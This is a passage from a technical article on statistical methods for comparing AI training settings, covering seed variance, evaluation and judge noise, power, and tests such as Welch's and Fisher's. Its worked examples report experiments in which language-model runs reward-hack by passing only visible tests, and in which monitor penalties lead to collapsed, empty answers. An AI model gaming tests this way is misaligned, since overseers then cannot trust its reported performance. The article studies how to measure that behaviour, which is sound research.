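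"Safe" here means only that 720 answers per copy revealed no significant difference, and more checkpoints would have passed a smaller test. Schreiber and Goldstein searched backwards from the end of training and took the first checkpoint that met this standard, so a checkpoint that scored well by chance could have made the limit too late. Some of the gap between steps 12 and 24 may therefore be evaluation noise. The standard also covers only ordinary prompts. When the researchers instructed the models to behave badly, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained insecure copy and 21% to 27% for the secure copy.

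OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not give access to intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. The effect fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. They tried only one reduced rate and report no repeat runs. If GPT-4o varies as much between seeds as the open models do, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 0.75 points. In that case, the 1.8-point improvement is probably real, but the remaining effect of 0.56 points could easily be zero or twice as large in another run.

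### Honest, hacking or collapsed

Averages are least informative when runs with the same setting end in distinct states. Jiang and colleagues list the result of every seed in a separate experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. The model solved short Python problems and could see only one of the tests for each. It earned a reward for passing the visible test, minus a small deduction for long code. Ten runs had no further penalty, and ten had a penalty of 10 times the score of a self-report monitor.

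After 120 steps, the researchers sorted the runs using 60 new problems. They classified a run as collapsed if it passed the visible test on fewer than 5% of the problems. They classified it as hacking if the share of problems on which it passed the visible test was more than 30 percentage points higher than the share on which it passed all tests. They called the remaining runs honest.

| State after 120 steps | λ = 0 | λ = 10 |
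|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 7 | 2 |
| Collapsed | 2 | 1 |
| Honest | 1 | 7 |

Across ten runs without a penalty, the gap between visible and full passes averaged 67 points. Seven runs had gaps between 88 and 98 points, and the other three had gaps between 0 and 8, so no run produced a model that cheats on about two-thirds of the problems, as the average would suggest.

These labels depend on the cut-offs. The single honest run without a penalty passed the visible test on 8% of problems and all tests on none, so it was labelled honest only because it rarely passed anything. With the penalty, one of the two hacking runs had a gap of 33 points between its visible-test and all-tests pass rates. It would have been labelled honest if it had passed only the visible test on two fewer of the 60 problems. The other was a clear case of hacking, passing the visible test on 92% of problems but all tests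 on only 7%. The seven honest runs with the penalty passed all tests on between 23% and 45% of problems. The penalty therefore seems to have changed how often each outcome occurs, but a significance test is needed to tell whether ten runs per weight are enough to establish this.

Counting collapsed runs separately keeps developers from mistaking them for safe ones. A model that solves nothing has no gap between visible and full passes, so a developer who measures only cheating would rate it as perfectly safe. Something similar happened in the larger experiment with Qwen3-8B, where Jiang and colleagues continued ten runs at λ = 10 to step 360. At that step, none of the ten cheated on the test problems, but their honest passes ranged from 0% to 35% of attempts, and one run gave no solution to 98% of the problems.

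A collapse is not always permanent. One of these runs left every solution empty at step 120, yet passed 17% of problems honestly at step 240 and 20% at step 360. With the self-report monitor, by contrast, the run with the most honest passes at step 120 fell from 40% to 5% by step 360, and nine of the ten runs ended with at least 88% of their solutions empty. Between steps 61 and 120, honest solutions in these runs received an average penalty of about 2, more than the reward of 1 for passing, so the model could do better by writing nothing. A self-report monitor trained on more complete labels did not cause this decline.

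The stopping step affected whether ten seeds were enough to show a difference between the monitors. At step 120, the runs with Jiang and colleagues' own monitor had 5.8 points more honest passes than those with the self-report monitor (95% interval −4.7 to +16.3). By step 240, the difference had grown to 19.5 points (interval 12.0 to 26.7).

When runs end in such different states, developers learn more from the number of runs in each state than from an average and a standard deviation. They also need to train enough runs to see the bad states. If three runs in ten end up hacking or collapsed, as they did with the penalty on Qwen3.5-4B, a developer who trains three runs has a 34% chance (0.7³) of seeing only honest ones.

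## How can training variance be told apart from evaluation noise?

When researchers score each run once, the spread in scores includes both training variance and evaluation noise. Scoring every run more than once separates the two, because repeated scores of one checkpoint differ only because of evaluation noise. This standard statistical method works for any score, but most measurements of evaluation noise come from tests of knowledge, coding and conversation rather than safety.

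### Several runs, each scored several times

In a *nested* experiment, a developer trains *n* runs of one setting with different seeds and scores each checkpoint *m* times. The score of run *i* on its *j*th scoring is

*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

The average of independent deviations has their variance divided by their number. The overall mean contains *n* run deviations and *nm* scoring errors, so

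variance of the overall mean = *σ*ᵤ²/*n* + *σ*ₑ²/(*nm*)

where *σ*ᵤ² is the training variance and *σ*ₑ² is the variance of one scoring. Extra scorings shrink only the second term, while extra runs shrink both.

To estimate *σ*ᵤ², the developer averages the scores of each run and computes the variance between these run means. That variance is too large on average, because each run mean still contains scoring error with a variance of *σ*ₑ²/*m*. The estimate therefore subtracts it:

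estimated training variance = variance between run means − (average variance within runs)/*m*

Suppose that three runs, each scored twice, get 82 and 80, 78 and 76, and 85 and 83. The run means are 81, 77 and 84, with a variance of 12.3, and the two scores of each run have a variance of 2. The estimated training variance is 12.3 − 2/2 = 11.3, which is a standard deviation of 3.4 points. An upper limit on the noise can replace repeated scoring. The widest spread that Fraser and colleagues found had a standard deviation of about 4 points, with at most 2 points of sampling noise. Subtracting the noise variance leaves a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.

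The estimate of training variance can be negative. If the three runs had scored 84 and 76, 79 and 81, and 83 and 77, every run mean would be 80 and the estimate would be 0 − 17.3/2, or −8.7. A negative estimate means that the run means are closer together than expected from scoring noise alone, which happens about half the time when the true training variance is zero. Researchers usually report a negative estimate as zero, because a variance can't be negative, but the runs may still differ in quality if the scoring was too noisy to reveal it. Negative estimates should be kept when averaging over several settings, because replacing them with zeros makes the average too high.

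Evaluation noise is much easier to estimate than training variance, because repeated answers to each question give a separate estimate of it. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) simulated a test of 100 questions with five answers to each, all with a 50% chance of being right. Noise estimates based on the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on how much the answers to each question varied.

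This shortcut works only if chance affects each question independently, as it does when a model samples its answers. But changing the training seed changes the answers to many questions together. In a test with 440 questions and a 20% failure rate, the shortcut would give a standard deviation between runs of at most 1.9 percentage points, even if the runs' true scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. A better estimate of training variance requires more runs.

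The runs should also differ in everything that will be random in future runs. If a developer repeats training with a new data order but the same initial weights, the estimate leaves out the variance due to the initial weights. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* recommends randomising as many sources of variation as possible. Its evidence comes from general machine learning, where the ideal experiment repeats the whole hyperparameter search for every run. An experiment with only one search used 1/51 of the compute, and randomising more of the other sources brought its results closer to those of the ideal experiment.

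### More runs or more scorings

In the standing example, suppose that a checkpoint fails on 20% of prompts and the test has 440 of them. One scoring then has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8/440), or 1.9 points, if the prompts are independent and new each time. It is at most 1.9 points if the prompts stay the same, since only the answers and verdicts then change. With 4.4 points as the standard deviation of the true scores, the standard errors are

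one run scored ten times: √(4.4² + 1.9²/10) ≈ 4.4 points

five runs scored once each: √((4.4² + 1.9²)/5) ≈ 2.1 points

Ten scorings of one run therefore give a less precise estimate of the setting's mean than five scorings spread over five runs. However, training five runs costs more. If a run costs *C* and a scoring costs *c*, a budget *B* pays for *B*/(*C* + *mc*) runs with *m* scorings each, and the variance of the overall mean is

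(*σ*ᵤ² + *σ*ₑ²/*m*) × (*C* + *mc*)/*B*

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on *m*. One is proportional to *σ*ᵤ²*cm* and grows with the number of scorings, while the other is proportional to *σ*ₑ²*C*/*m* and shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

best *m* = √(*C*/*c* × *σ*ₑ²/*σ*ᵤ²)

If training a run costs 100 times as much as scoring it once, the best number of scorings per run is 10 × 1.9/4.4, or about 4. The exact number matters little here, because for the same budget, scoring each run once gives a standard error about 5% larger than scoring it four times, and scoring it ten times gives one about 1% larger. The best number is higher for a more stable recipe, and would be 19 if the training standard deviation were 1 point instead of 4.4. It doesn't depend on the budget, so a developer with more money should train more runs rather than score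 each run more often.

These calculations assume that each scoring uses new prompts. Many developers score every run on the same benchmark, and training more runs then doesn't reduce any error from its choice of prompts. In the extreme case where the whole 1.9 points comes from that choice, the mean of five runs has a standard error of √(4.4²/5 + 1.9²), or 2.7 points, instead of 2.1.

### How much prompts, answers and judges contribute

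Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treated the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger population and split the noise accordingly. For *N* prompts with *K* sampled answers each, leaving aside errors by the judge,

variance of the score = (*V*ₚ + *V*ₐ/*K*)/*N*

Here *V*ₚ is the variance of the true failure rate from prompt to prompt, and *V*ₐ is the average variance between answers to the same prompt. Using more prompts reduces the evaluation noise from both sources, while using more answers per prompt reduces only the noise from *V*ₐ.

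At an average failure rate of 20%, the variance from the choice of prompts (*V*ₚ) and the variance from sampling answers (*V*ₐ) always add up to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, but the split can vary. If a model always fails on a fifth of the prompts and never on the others, all the noise comes from the choice of prompts, and extra answers per prompt don't reduce it. If it fails 20% of the time on every prompt, all the noise comes from sampling, and ten answers per prompt cut the variance to a tenth. Miller worked through a case in between, with success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Two answers per prompt reduced the variance by a third and four by half, but no number of answers could reduce it by more than two thirds.

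An average score does not show how much of the variation comes from repeated answers to the same question and how much comes from differences between questions. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of language models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent when they answered the same question again on word problems about simple tables than on a task about logical fallacies, but their performance on the word problems varied more from question to question.

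NIST also distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on all similar questions. The choice of questions adds error only to the second, so a developer can ignore *V*ₚ when testing whether a model refuses 440 particular requests, but needs to include it when estimating how the model handles harmful requests in general. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

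Judges add a third source of noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives the largest breakdown of noise for a safety test. Messing collected four models' answers to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and had three judges label the 141 usable answers under several wordings of their instructions. He also analysed MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that needs no judge.

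In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) studied MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that judges grade from 1 to 10. Five models answered each question ten times, and the same five models graded all the answers. The MT-Bench row in the table follows from their estimates for Llama 3.3 70B with one answer per question and one judge.

| Test | Choice of prompts | Sampled answers | Judge | Other |
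|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate (Messing) | 21%, including answers | not separate | 73% | 6% |
| MMLU (Messing) | 80% | under 1% | none | about 20% |
| MT-Bench (Zhu and colleagues) | 2% | 1% | 95% | 3% |

Each figure is a share of the variance of the average score, so it depends on the number of prompts, answers and judges in that experiment. The share for sampled answers on MMLU is small partly because Messing averaged over eight repetitions. "Other" on MMLU is mainly differences between the models, including differences in which questions are hard for them.

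The judge shares in the table matter most to a developer who wants to know the true failure rate. They include differences in how strict judges are overall, which a developer who uses one judge for all settings can often ignore. With those differences removed, the choice of questions accounts for 39% of the remaining variance in the MT-Bench row, sampled answers for 11%, and a residual for the other half. The residual includes a judge's random errors and its disagreements with other judges on particular answers. For Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Zhu and colleagues estimated the variance from sampled answers at 0.000, possibly because negative estimates were set to zero.

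A judge can also give the same answer different scores, though this matters less for an average over many prompts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that, across repeated gradings, 44.7% of the variance in single scores was noise within a question. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used a nested design to compare this noise with the noise from sampled answers, collecting three sets of answers from each model and having a panel of three judges grade every set three times. New answers added roughly 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as new gradings did, so collecting new answers was the better use of the budget.

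None of these breakdowns includes a level for the training run. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, likewise describes evaluation data as repetitions grouped by question, and questions grouped by subject area. Error bars from such an analysis describe only the checkpoint tested, so they can be correct for that checkpoint but far too narrow for a claim about the setting.

### Same prompts, related prompts

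When two models answer the same prompts, some of the noise cancels from the difference between their scores. A test with unusually hard prompts lowers both scores, so the difference changes less than either score does. Miller gives the variance of the difference as

variance with separate prompts − 2 × covariance of the true rates/*N*

The covariance is large when the models fail on the same prompts. The corrected correlation was 0.984 for Chang and colleagues' models that differed only in the post-training seed. If both models' rates vary equally across prompts, using the same prompts removes about 98% of the prompt variance from the difference. The benefit could be smaller for two models trained with different penalty weights, because they may be less alike.

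Randomness in the answers does not cancel when two models get the same prompts, because each model samples separately. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests of correctness and found that sampled answers usually added more noise to the difference than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, two models near 50% have to differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the analysis ignores that they were given the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over many answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

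Training variance does not cancel either, because each run keeps its own deviation *u*. Wang also compared models that differed only in their training seed. On one benchmark, these pairs showed statistically significant differences more often than expected if the seed had no effect, and on another they showed them less often.

Related prompts cause the opposite problem, because they make a test look more precise than it is. Safety tests often repeat one harmful request in several wordings or jailbreak templates. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated requests. *Clustered* standard errors allow for this by adding the covariance between prompts in the same group. For groups of equal size *g* with a correlation *r* between their prompts, the variance grows by a factor of

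1 + (*g* − 1) × *r*

If the 440 prompts were 44 requests in ten wordings each, with a correlation of 0.5 between wordings of the same request, the variance would increase by a factor of 5.5. The standard error would rise from 1.9 to 4.5 points, as if the test had only 80 independent prompts. Miller found corrections of similar size in real tests. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, where 9,622 questions refer to 588 passages, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics problems into several languages. When two models answer the same grouped prompts, the correction applies to the differences between their scores.

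### Scoring at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to 0 removes sampling randomness but not training variance, because two runs of the same recipe still have different weights. Some evaluation noise can also remain. Messing cites measurements by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which accuracy at temperature 0 varied with computing infrastructure, with a standard deviation of up to nine points.

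Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions. At temperature 1, the variance between questions is 1/12, and the variance between answers to the same question is 1/6. Averaging more answers per question can remove the second part. At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above 50% and always gets it wrong otherwise, so the variance between questions rises to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures, but at temperature 0 only adding more questions can reduce it.

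Wang saw a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from sampling answers at temperature 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same.

A model that gives a harmful answer to some request 10% of the time at a higher temperature may never give one at temperature 0. If users will sample at the higher temperature, a developer should test at that temperature and collect several answers per prompt.

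### When the judge is consistently wrong

Adding prompts, answers or runs does not remove a judge's systematic error. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a judge with position bias, which favours an answer because of its position in a comparison.

Using several judges helps when their errors differ. In Messing's safety data, using three judges and three wordings of the instructions cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of the usual single scoring. Using five wordings and eight repetitions raised the cost to 120 times that of a single scoring and cut the error by only another 5%. Zhu and colleagues avoid the extra cost by rotating the judges, so that each grades an equal share of the answers and differences in their average scores cancel. With five gradings per question, a single randomly chosen judge disagreed with the full panel about which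 model was best in 51% of trials, and rotation reduced this to 20%.

The comparison here is with the panel's own average, so it would not reveal an error that all the judges share. Human labels are the usual check for such errors.

A judge's error cancels out of a comparison between settings only if it is the same for every setting. In the MT-Bench experiment, the gap between judges' scores varied widely with the model being judged. Qwen 2.5 7B gave both itself and Gemini 3 Flash 8.02, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Qwen 5.99 and Gemini 8.68. Two settings of one base model will usually produce more similar answers than two different models, but a safety setting can change how a model phrases its refusals, so a judge's error may still differ between settings.

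Suppose two models, each trained with a different setting, both give harmful answers to 10% of prompts and refuse the rest. If the judge mistakes 10% of the first model's refusals for harmful answers and 20% of the second's, the measured failure rates are 19% and 28%. More runs would make this false difference of 9 points look more certain, so the developer needs human labels for a sample of answers from each setting.

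## How many runs does a reliable comparison need?

Even ten runs per setting can be too few to settle a comparison, so it helps to work out beforehand how many are needed. A test can miss a real difference between settings, or it can give a *false positive* by detecting a difference when the true means are equal. Its *power* is the probability that it detects a real difference of a stated size. That size is the *effect size*, which researchers often express as a multiple of the standard deviation between runs. Most tests produce a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true means were equal. By convention, a difference is significant when *p* is below 0.05.

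Most of the advice on testing comes from reinforcement learning research on video games and simulated robots, published between 2018 and 2023. Papers on language models mainly apply the same calculations to their own results.

### From a standard deviation to a number of runs

Suppose a developer trains *n* runs with each of two settings, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of *σ* under both. Each setting's average score then has a variance of *σ*²/*n*, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). If the true means are equal, the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction 5% of the time, so a test at the 5% level uses 1.96 standard errors as its threshold.

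For 90% power, the true difference has to lie 1.28 standard errors above the threshold, because a normally distributed value falls more than 1.28 standard deviations below its mean only 10% of the time. Therefore

difference = (1.96 + 1.28) × *σ*√(2/*n*)

*n* = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × *σ*/difference)²

Here *σ* describes measured scores, so it includes evaluation noise. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Accepting 80% power replaces 1.28 with 0.84 and reduces the number of runs by about a quarter. The formula treats *σ* as known, and estimating it from the same runs requires roughly one more run per setting.

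Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this calculation for a model with 36 billion weights that they were fine-tuning to reason in Greek. They had built five more training corpora because accuracy would not improve. Then they trained one configuration with three seeds, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their reasoning benchmark, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Their largest single-run effect was 6.3 points, which would take about 11 runs per setting to detect, and an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. They could not do that many runs, so they dropped five conclusions that they had already written down.

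One accuracy effect survived, a difference of 6.9 points associated with a second phase of training and estimated from 15 separately trained models. A *permutation test*, which compares the observed difference with those produced by shuffling the labels among the runs, gave *p* = 0.0008. A sweep that varies several settings at once can use its runs in a similar way. Every run with a given penalty weight counts towards that weight's average, whatever the learning rate, provided the effect of the penalty weight doesn't depend heavily on the learning rate.

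In the standing example, detecting a true difference of 3 points requires 46 runs per setting. With one run of each, the true difference would have to be about 20 points for 90% power. The threshold for the observed difference is 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, standard deviations, which is 12 points here. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a paper on speech models, uses the same multiple for the smallest difference between two single runs that exceeds seed variation.

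Reducing the standard deviation, *σ*, can take less compute than adding runs. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a self-published book on reinforcement learning for language models, gives an example with a standard deviation of 5 points and 80% power. Detecting differences of 5, 3 and 2 points then takes about 16, 44 and 99 runs per setting. In one of Verma's experiments, storing weights in four-bit numbers cut the standard deviation to about a third, which reduced the number of runs needed for the same claim from 56 to six or seven. However, a change like this also alters the training recipe, so the result may not carry over to training without it.

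### How uncertain the standard deviation is

The figure of 11 runs depends on a standard deviation estimated from only three scores. If scores are normally distributed, (*n* − 1)*s*²/*σ*² follows a chi-square distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, where *s* is the estimate from *n* runs. For three runs, this gives a 95% interval for *σ* from 0.52 to 6.3 times *s*, or from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take 3 runs per setting if *σ* is at the lower end of this interval and about 400 if it is at the upper end.

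It is doubtful that these scores follow a normal distribution. Two are almost equal and the third is nearly 8 points lower, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret as an occasional failure rather than ordinary scatter. If they are right, three runs without a failure would have had a standard deviation close to zero, and the formula would have given a very small number of runs.

Small pilot studies tend to underestimate *σ*. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, showed that the standard deviation from five runs is about 6% too low on average and can easily be 40% too low. With an error of 40%, a developer looking for a difference of 0.9 standard deviations would plan 7 runs per setting instead of the 17 needed. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and more runs in the experiment than the formula prescribes. Twenty runs narrow the interval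 for *σ* to between 0.76 and 1.46 times the estimate, but the experiment may still need about half or twice the calculated number of runs.

Few language model developers can afford a pilot of that size, and using a standard deviation from another experiment is risky. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, the required number of seeds changed by more than a factor of two when the training set grew from 460 to 960 hours of speech. It is more practical to calculate the number of runs for a low and a high value of *σ*. If even the low value requires more runs than the budget allows, the developer can't answer the question with that experiment and should look for a larger change of setting or a less variable score.

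### Which test to use with few runs

Colas and colleagues begin their 2018 paper by comparing an algorithm with itself. They ran the same code on two sets of five seeds to control a simulated running robot. One set appeared better than the other at *p* = 0.031, and a confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

The *p*-value came from *Welch's t-test*. The test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error, which it estimates from each setting's own spread:

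*t* = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

The test then compares *t* with a distribution that has wider tails when there are fewer runs, so small samples need a larger *t*. Estimating the spread separately for each setting suits safety comparisons, because a penalty that only just deters cheating can produce a far larger spread than a strong one. The formula for the number of runs then uses *σ*₁² + *σ*₂² in place of 2*σ*².

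The confidence interval came from the *bootstrap*, which draws *n* scores at random from the *n* observed ones, with repeats allowed, averages them, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. The bootstrap needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it treats the observed runs as if they were all the runs that could occur. With few runs, the interval is usually too narrow. When Colas and colleagues repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm into two groups of five, the bootstrap found a false difference about 10% of the time, while Welch's test did so slightly more than 5% of the time.

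*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) later reported a larger comparison of tests. It used simulated scores with normal, skewed and two-peaked distributions, and 192 real runs of each of two algorithms. The table gives the power of Welch's test at the 5% level for normally distributed scores.

| True difference | 3 runs each | 5 runs each | 10 runs each |
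|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 5% | 9% | 19% |
| 1 standard deviation | 12% | 27% | 55% |
| 2 standard deviations | 37% | 77% | 99% |

With three runs per setting, the test would miss a 4.4-point difference in the standing example nearly nine times out of ten. With twenty runs per setting, it would detect that difference 86% of the time.

Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs per setting, or permutation tests with fewer than 10, because they give too many false positives. Welch's test was the most reliable overall, but its false positive rate still reached up to about 10% when at least one distribution was skewed, and adding runs did not fix this. Safety scores are likely to be skewed if most runs are nearly harmless and a few are very bad. When in doubt, Colas and colleagues suggest testing at the 1% level, which requires about 40%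 more runs for the same power.

Textbooks often recommend *rank tests* for scores that are not normally distributed. The best-known rank test, the Mann–Whitney test, uses only the order of the scores. With three runs per setting, it cannot reach significance at the usual 0.05 level, because six scores can fall into two groups of three in 20 ways and the most extreme result has a two-sided *p*-value of 2/20, or 0.1. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of training a small language model with three seeds each. The worst run of the better method beat the best run of the other on every reported measure. The gap in success rate between those two runs was 3.3 points on one version of the benchmark and 4.4 on another. A rank test would still give *p* = 0.1, because it does not use the size of the gap.

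More runs remove this limit, but rank tests also react to differences in the shape of two distributions. When Colas and colleagues compared a skewed distribution with a symmetric one that had the same median, the false positive rate rose as they added runs. If every run cheats without a penalty and only some cheat with it, the penalty has changed the shape in much the same way, so a significant rank test would not show that the typical run had improved.

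In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari video games. They then drew small samples of these runs to see what a researcher with fewer runs would have concluded. Published comparisons had used 3 to 20 runs and reported the median score across games, but estimating that median precisely took 50 to 100 runs. At least one published ranking was probably in the wrong order.

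They proposed the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of all scores and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs than the median and resists outliers. They combined it with a bootstrap that draws runs separately for each game. The resulting intervals were accurate with 10 runs per game but too narrow with three. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still refers readers to these intervals.

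Ten runs were enough for Agarwal and colleagues because they trained a separate model for each of the 26 games in every run, which gave 260 independently trained models per algorithm. A developer who trains a language model three times and scores each version on 26 safety tests has 78 scores but only three runs, and a lucky seed can affect all 26 of a version's scores. The advice to avoid the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs is more relevant to this developer.

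Another drawback of the interquartile mean for safety is that it leaves out the runs the developer may care about most. It describes the typical run well, but with the penalty on Qwen3.5-4B, where two of ten runs ended up cheating, it would discard both.

Agarwal and colleagues also advise against significance tests, because readers tend to take a non-significant difference as proof of no difference, and with enough data even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. They prefer an interval that shows how large the difference could be. A developer can still use a power calculation to plan the experiment and then report the result as an interval.

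### When each run either fails or doesn't

If runs end in distinct states, a developer can count the bad ones and compare the counts. *Fisher's exact test* does this without assuming any distribution of scores. In the Qwen3.5-4B experiment, 7 of 10 runs without a penalty and 2 of 10 with it ended up hacking, so there were 9 hacking runs among 20. If the penalty made no difference, every way of assigning the 9 hacking labels to the 20 runs would be equally likely. There are 167,960 ways, and 5,860 of them put seven or more in the group without a penalty. The same number put seven or more in the other group, so

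*p* = 2 × 5,860/167,960 ≈ 0.07

The difference is not significant by the usual convention, but it could still be large. Newcombe's method, a standard one, gives a 95% interval of 7 to 74 percentage points for the reduction in hacking. The interval excludes zero even though Fisher's test misses significance, because Fisher's test is conservative with small counts. The result is best read as fairly good evidence that the penalty helps, but almost no evidence of how much.

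The *p*-value also depends on the definition of a bad run. One of the two hacking runs with the penalty was only just over the cut-off. If it had counted as honest, the comparison would have been 7 hacking runs against 1, with *p* = 0.02. Comparing honest runs instead, 1 against 7, also gives *p* = 0.02. A developer who chooses the cut-off or the category after seeing the results can often find a significant version, and so has to fix both before training starts.

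Comparing settings by counting bad runs requires many runs. With Fisher's test, detecting a fall in the share of bad runs from 70% to 20% with 90% power takes about 23 runs per setting, and detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes roughly 600.

A developer may also want to know how often a single setting fails. If a setting produces bad runs with probability *q*, the chance that *n* runs are all good is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance is 5%:

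*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Ten good runs out of ten, as with the Qwen3-8B runs that had stopped cheating by step 360, therefore still allow a failure rate of up to 26%. To show that the rate is below 5%, a developer needs 59 good runs in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If one run is bad, the developer needs 93 runs in total.

For larger *n*, the limit is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that none of 1,000 reasoning texts from an original model was in Greek, so by this rule the model reasons in Greek at most 0.3% of the time. That limit applies to the answers of one checkpoint, not to further runs of its recipe.

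### Sharing seeds between settings

Many researchers train every setting with the same list of seeds and compare the scores in pairs. If runs with the same seed have a correlation of *r* across settings, the difference between the two averages has a variance of

2*σ*²(1 − *r*)/*n*

Pairing halves the number of runs needed when *r* = 0.5 and saves none when *r* = 0. A paired test also has fewer degrees of freedom, which raises the threshold for *t* from 2.8 to 4.3 with three pairs.

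In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), the researchers compared two network designs on small maze-like tasks with 30 shared seeds. They fixed the list before training anything, so they could not drop inconvenient seeds later. The formula for the number of pairs uses the variance *V* of the differences within pairs, and for 80% power it is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V*/difference²

A shared seed is most likely to help in short, stable fine-tuning, where it gives both runs the same data order and the same starting values for the added weights. In reinforcement learning, models trained under different settings soon produce different attempts, so the runs have less in common. In long pretraining, even reruns with identical settings drifted nearly as far apart as runs with different seeds. A developer who doesn't know *r* can share seeds anyway, since doing so takes no extra effort, but must choose between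 a paired and an unpaired analysis before seeing the scores.

Applying both settings to the same base models is often more effective. Chang and colleagues estimated that a model's average jailbreak rate has a standard deviation of 2.7 points from the pretraining run and 2.1 points from the post-training seed. Detecting a 3-point difference between two safety settings with 90% power takes 28 models per setting if each model has its own pretraining run. If the settings share base models, the variation from pretraining cancels and 11 models per setting are enough, provided that a base model's strengths and weaknesses carry over equally to both settings.

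A paired permutation test can't produce a small *p*-value from only a few pairs. If two settings don't differ, each paired difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign, so the test compares the observed total with the totals from every possible combination of signs. Five pairs allow 32 combinations, so the two-sided *p*-value can't fall below 2/32, or about 0.06. With six pairs, the minimum is about 0.03. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained on random rewards, reports tests of this kind with up to 32 shared seeds.

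Using the same seeds for every model makes the measured differences between models more precise, but it can make the average across all models less precise. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), five models used the same nine seeds, which determined the topic of each trial and the false claim planted in it. Results with the same seed had a correlation of 0.69, so the 45 runs gave as much information about the overall average as 12 independent runs.

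Comparisons need repeated runs even when they all use the same published seed. Agarwal and colleagues point out that using one seed doesn't show how the methods would perform with other seeds, and that the seed may favour one method.

### Stopping early and comparing many settings

If a developer trains a few runs, tests for a difference, and adds more runs whenever the result is not significant, they will get too many false positives. Each extra test is another chance for random variation to produce a significant result. Five evenly spaced tests at the 5% level have a combined false positive rate of about 14%.

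*Sequential tests* let researchers check results repeatedly by making each check stricter. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) presents one for reinforcement learning. In the paper's examples, the researcher trains five runs of each algorithm, applies a permutation test to all the scores so far, and either stops or trains five more, up to a fixed maximum. Five runs each were enough to separate two popular algorithms on one simulated robot, but on another the same two were still indistinguishable after 30 runs each, the maximum. Using the same fixed number of runs for both robots would have meant too many for the first comparison or too few for the second.

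For small numbers of runs, the test's guarantee against false positives covers differences between whole distributions rather than means. The test may therefore stop because one setting is less predictable than another, even if their averages are equal. That could be worth knowing about a safety setting, but it is not evidence of a better average. The test's power is also partly unproven.

Comparing many settings increases false positives in the same way. If a sweep tests nine new settings against the current one at the 5% level, and none truly differs from it, the chance of at least one false positive is 37% when the tests are independent. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the level by the number of comparisons, so each test here uses 0.56%. In the example from Kirouane and Petrocheilos, this correction raises the number of runs needed to detect 6.3 points from 11 to 17 per setting. *Holm's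 method* applies the strictest level only to the smallest *p*-value and relaxes it step by step for the others, which gives the same protection with more power. Researchers can also limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported differences that are false, which is less strict and suits a first screening of many settings.

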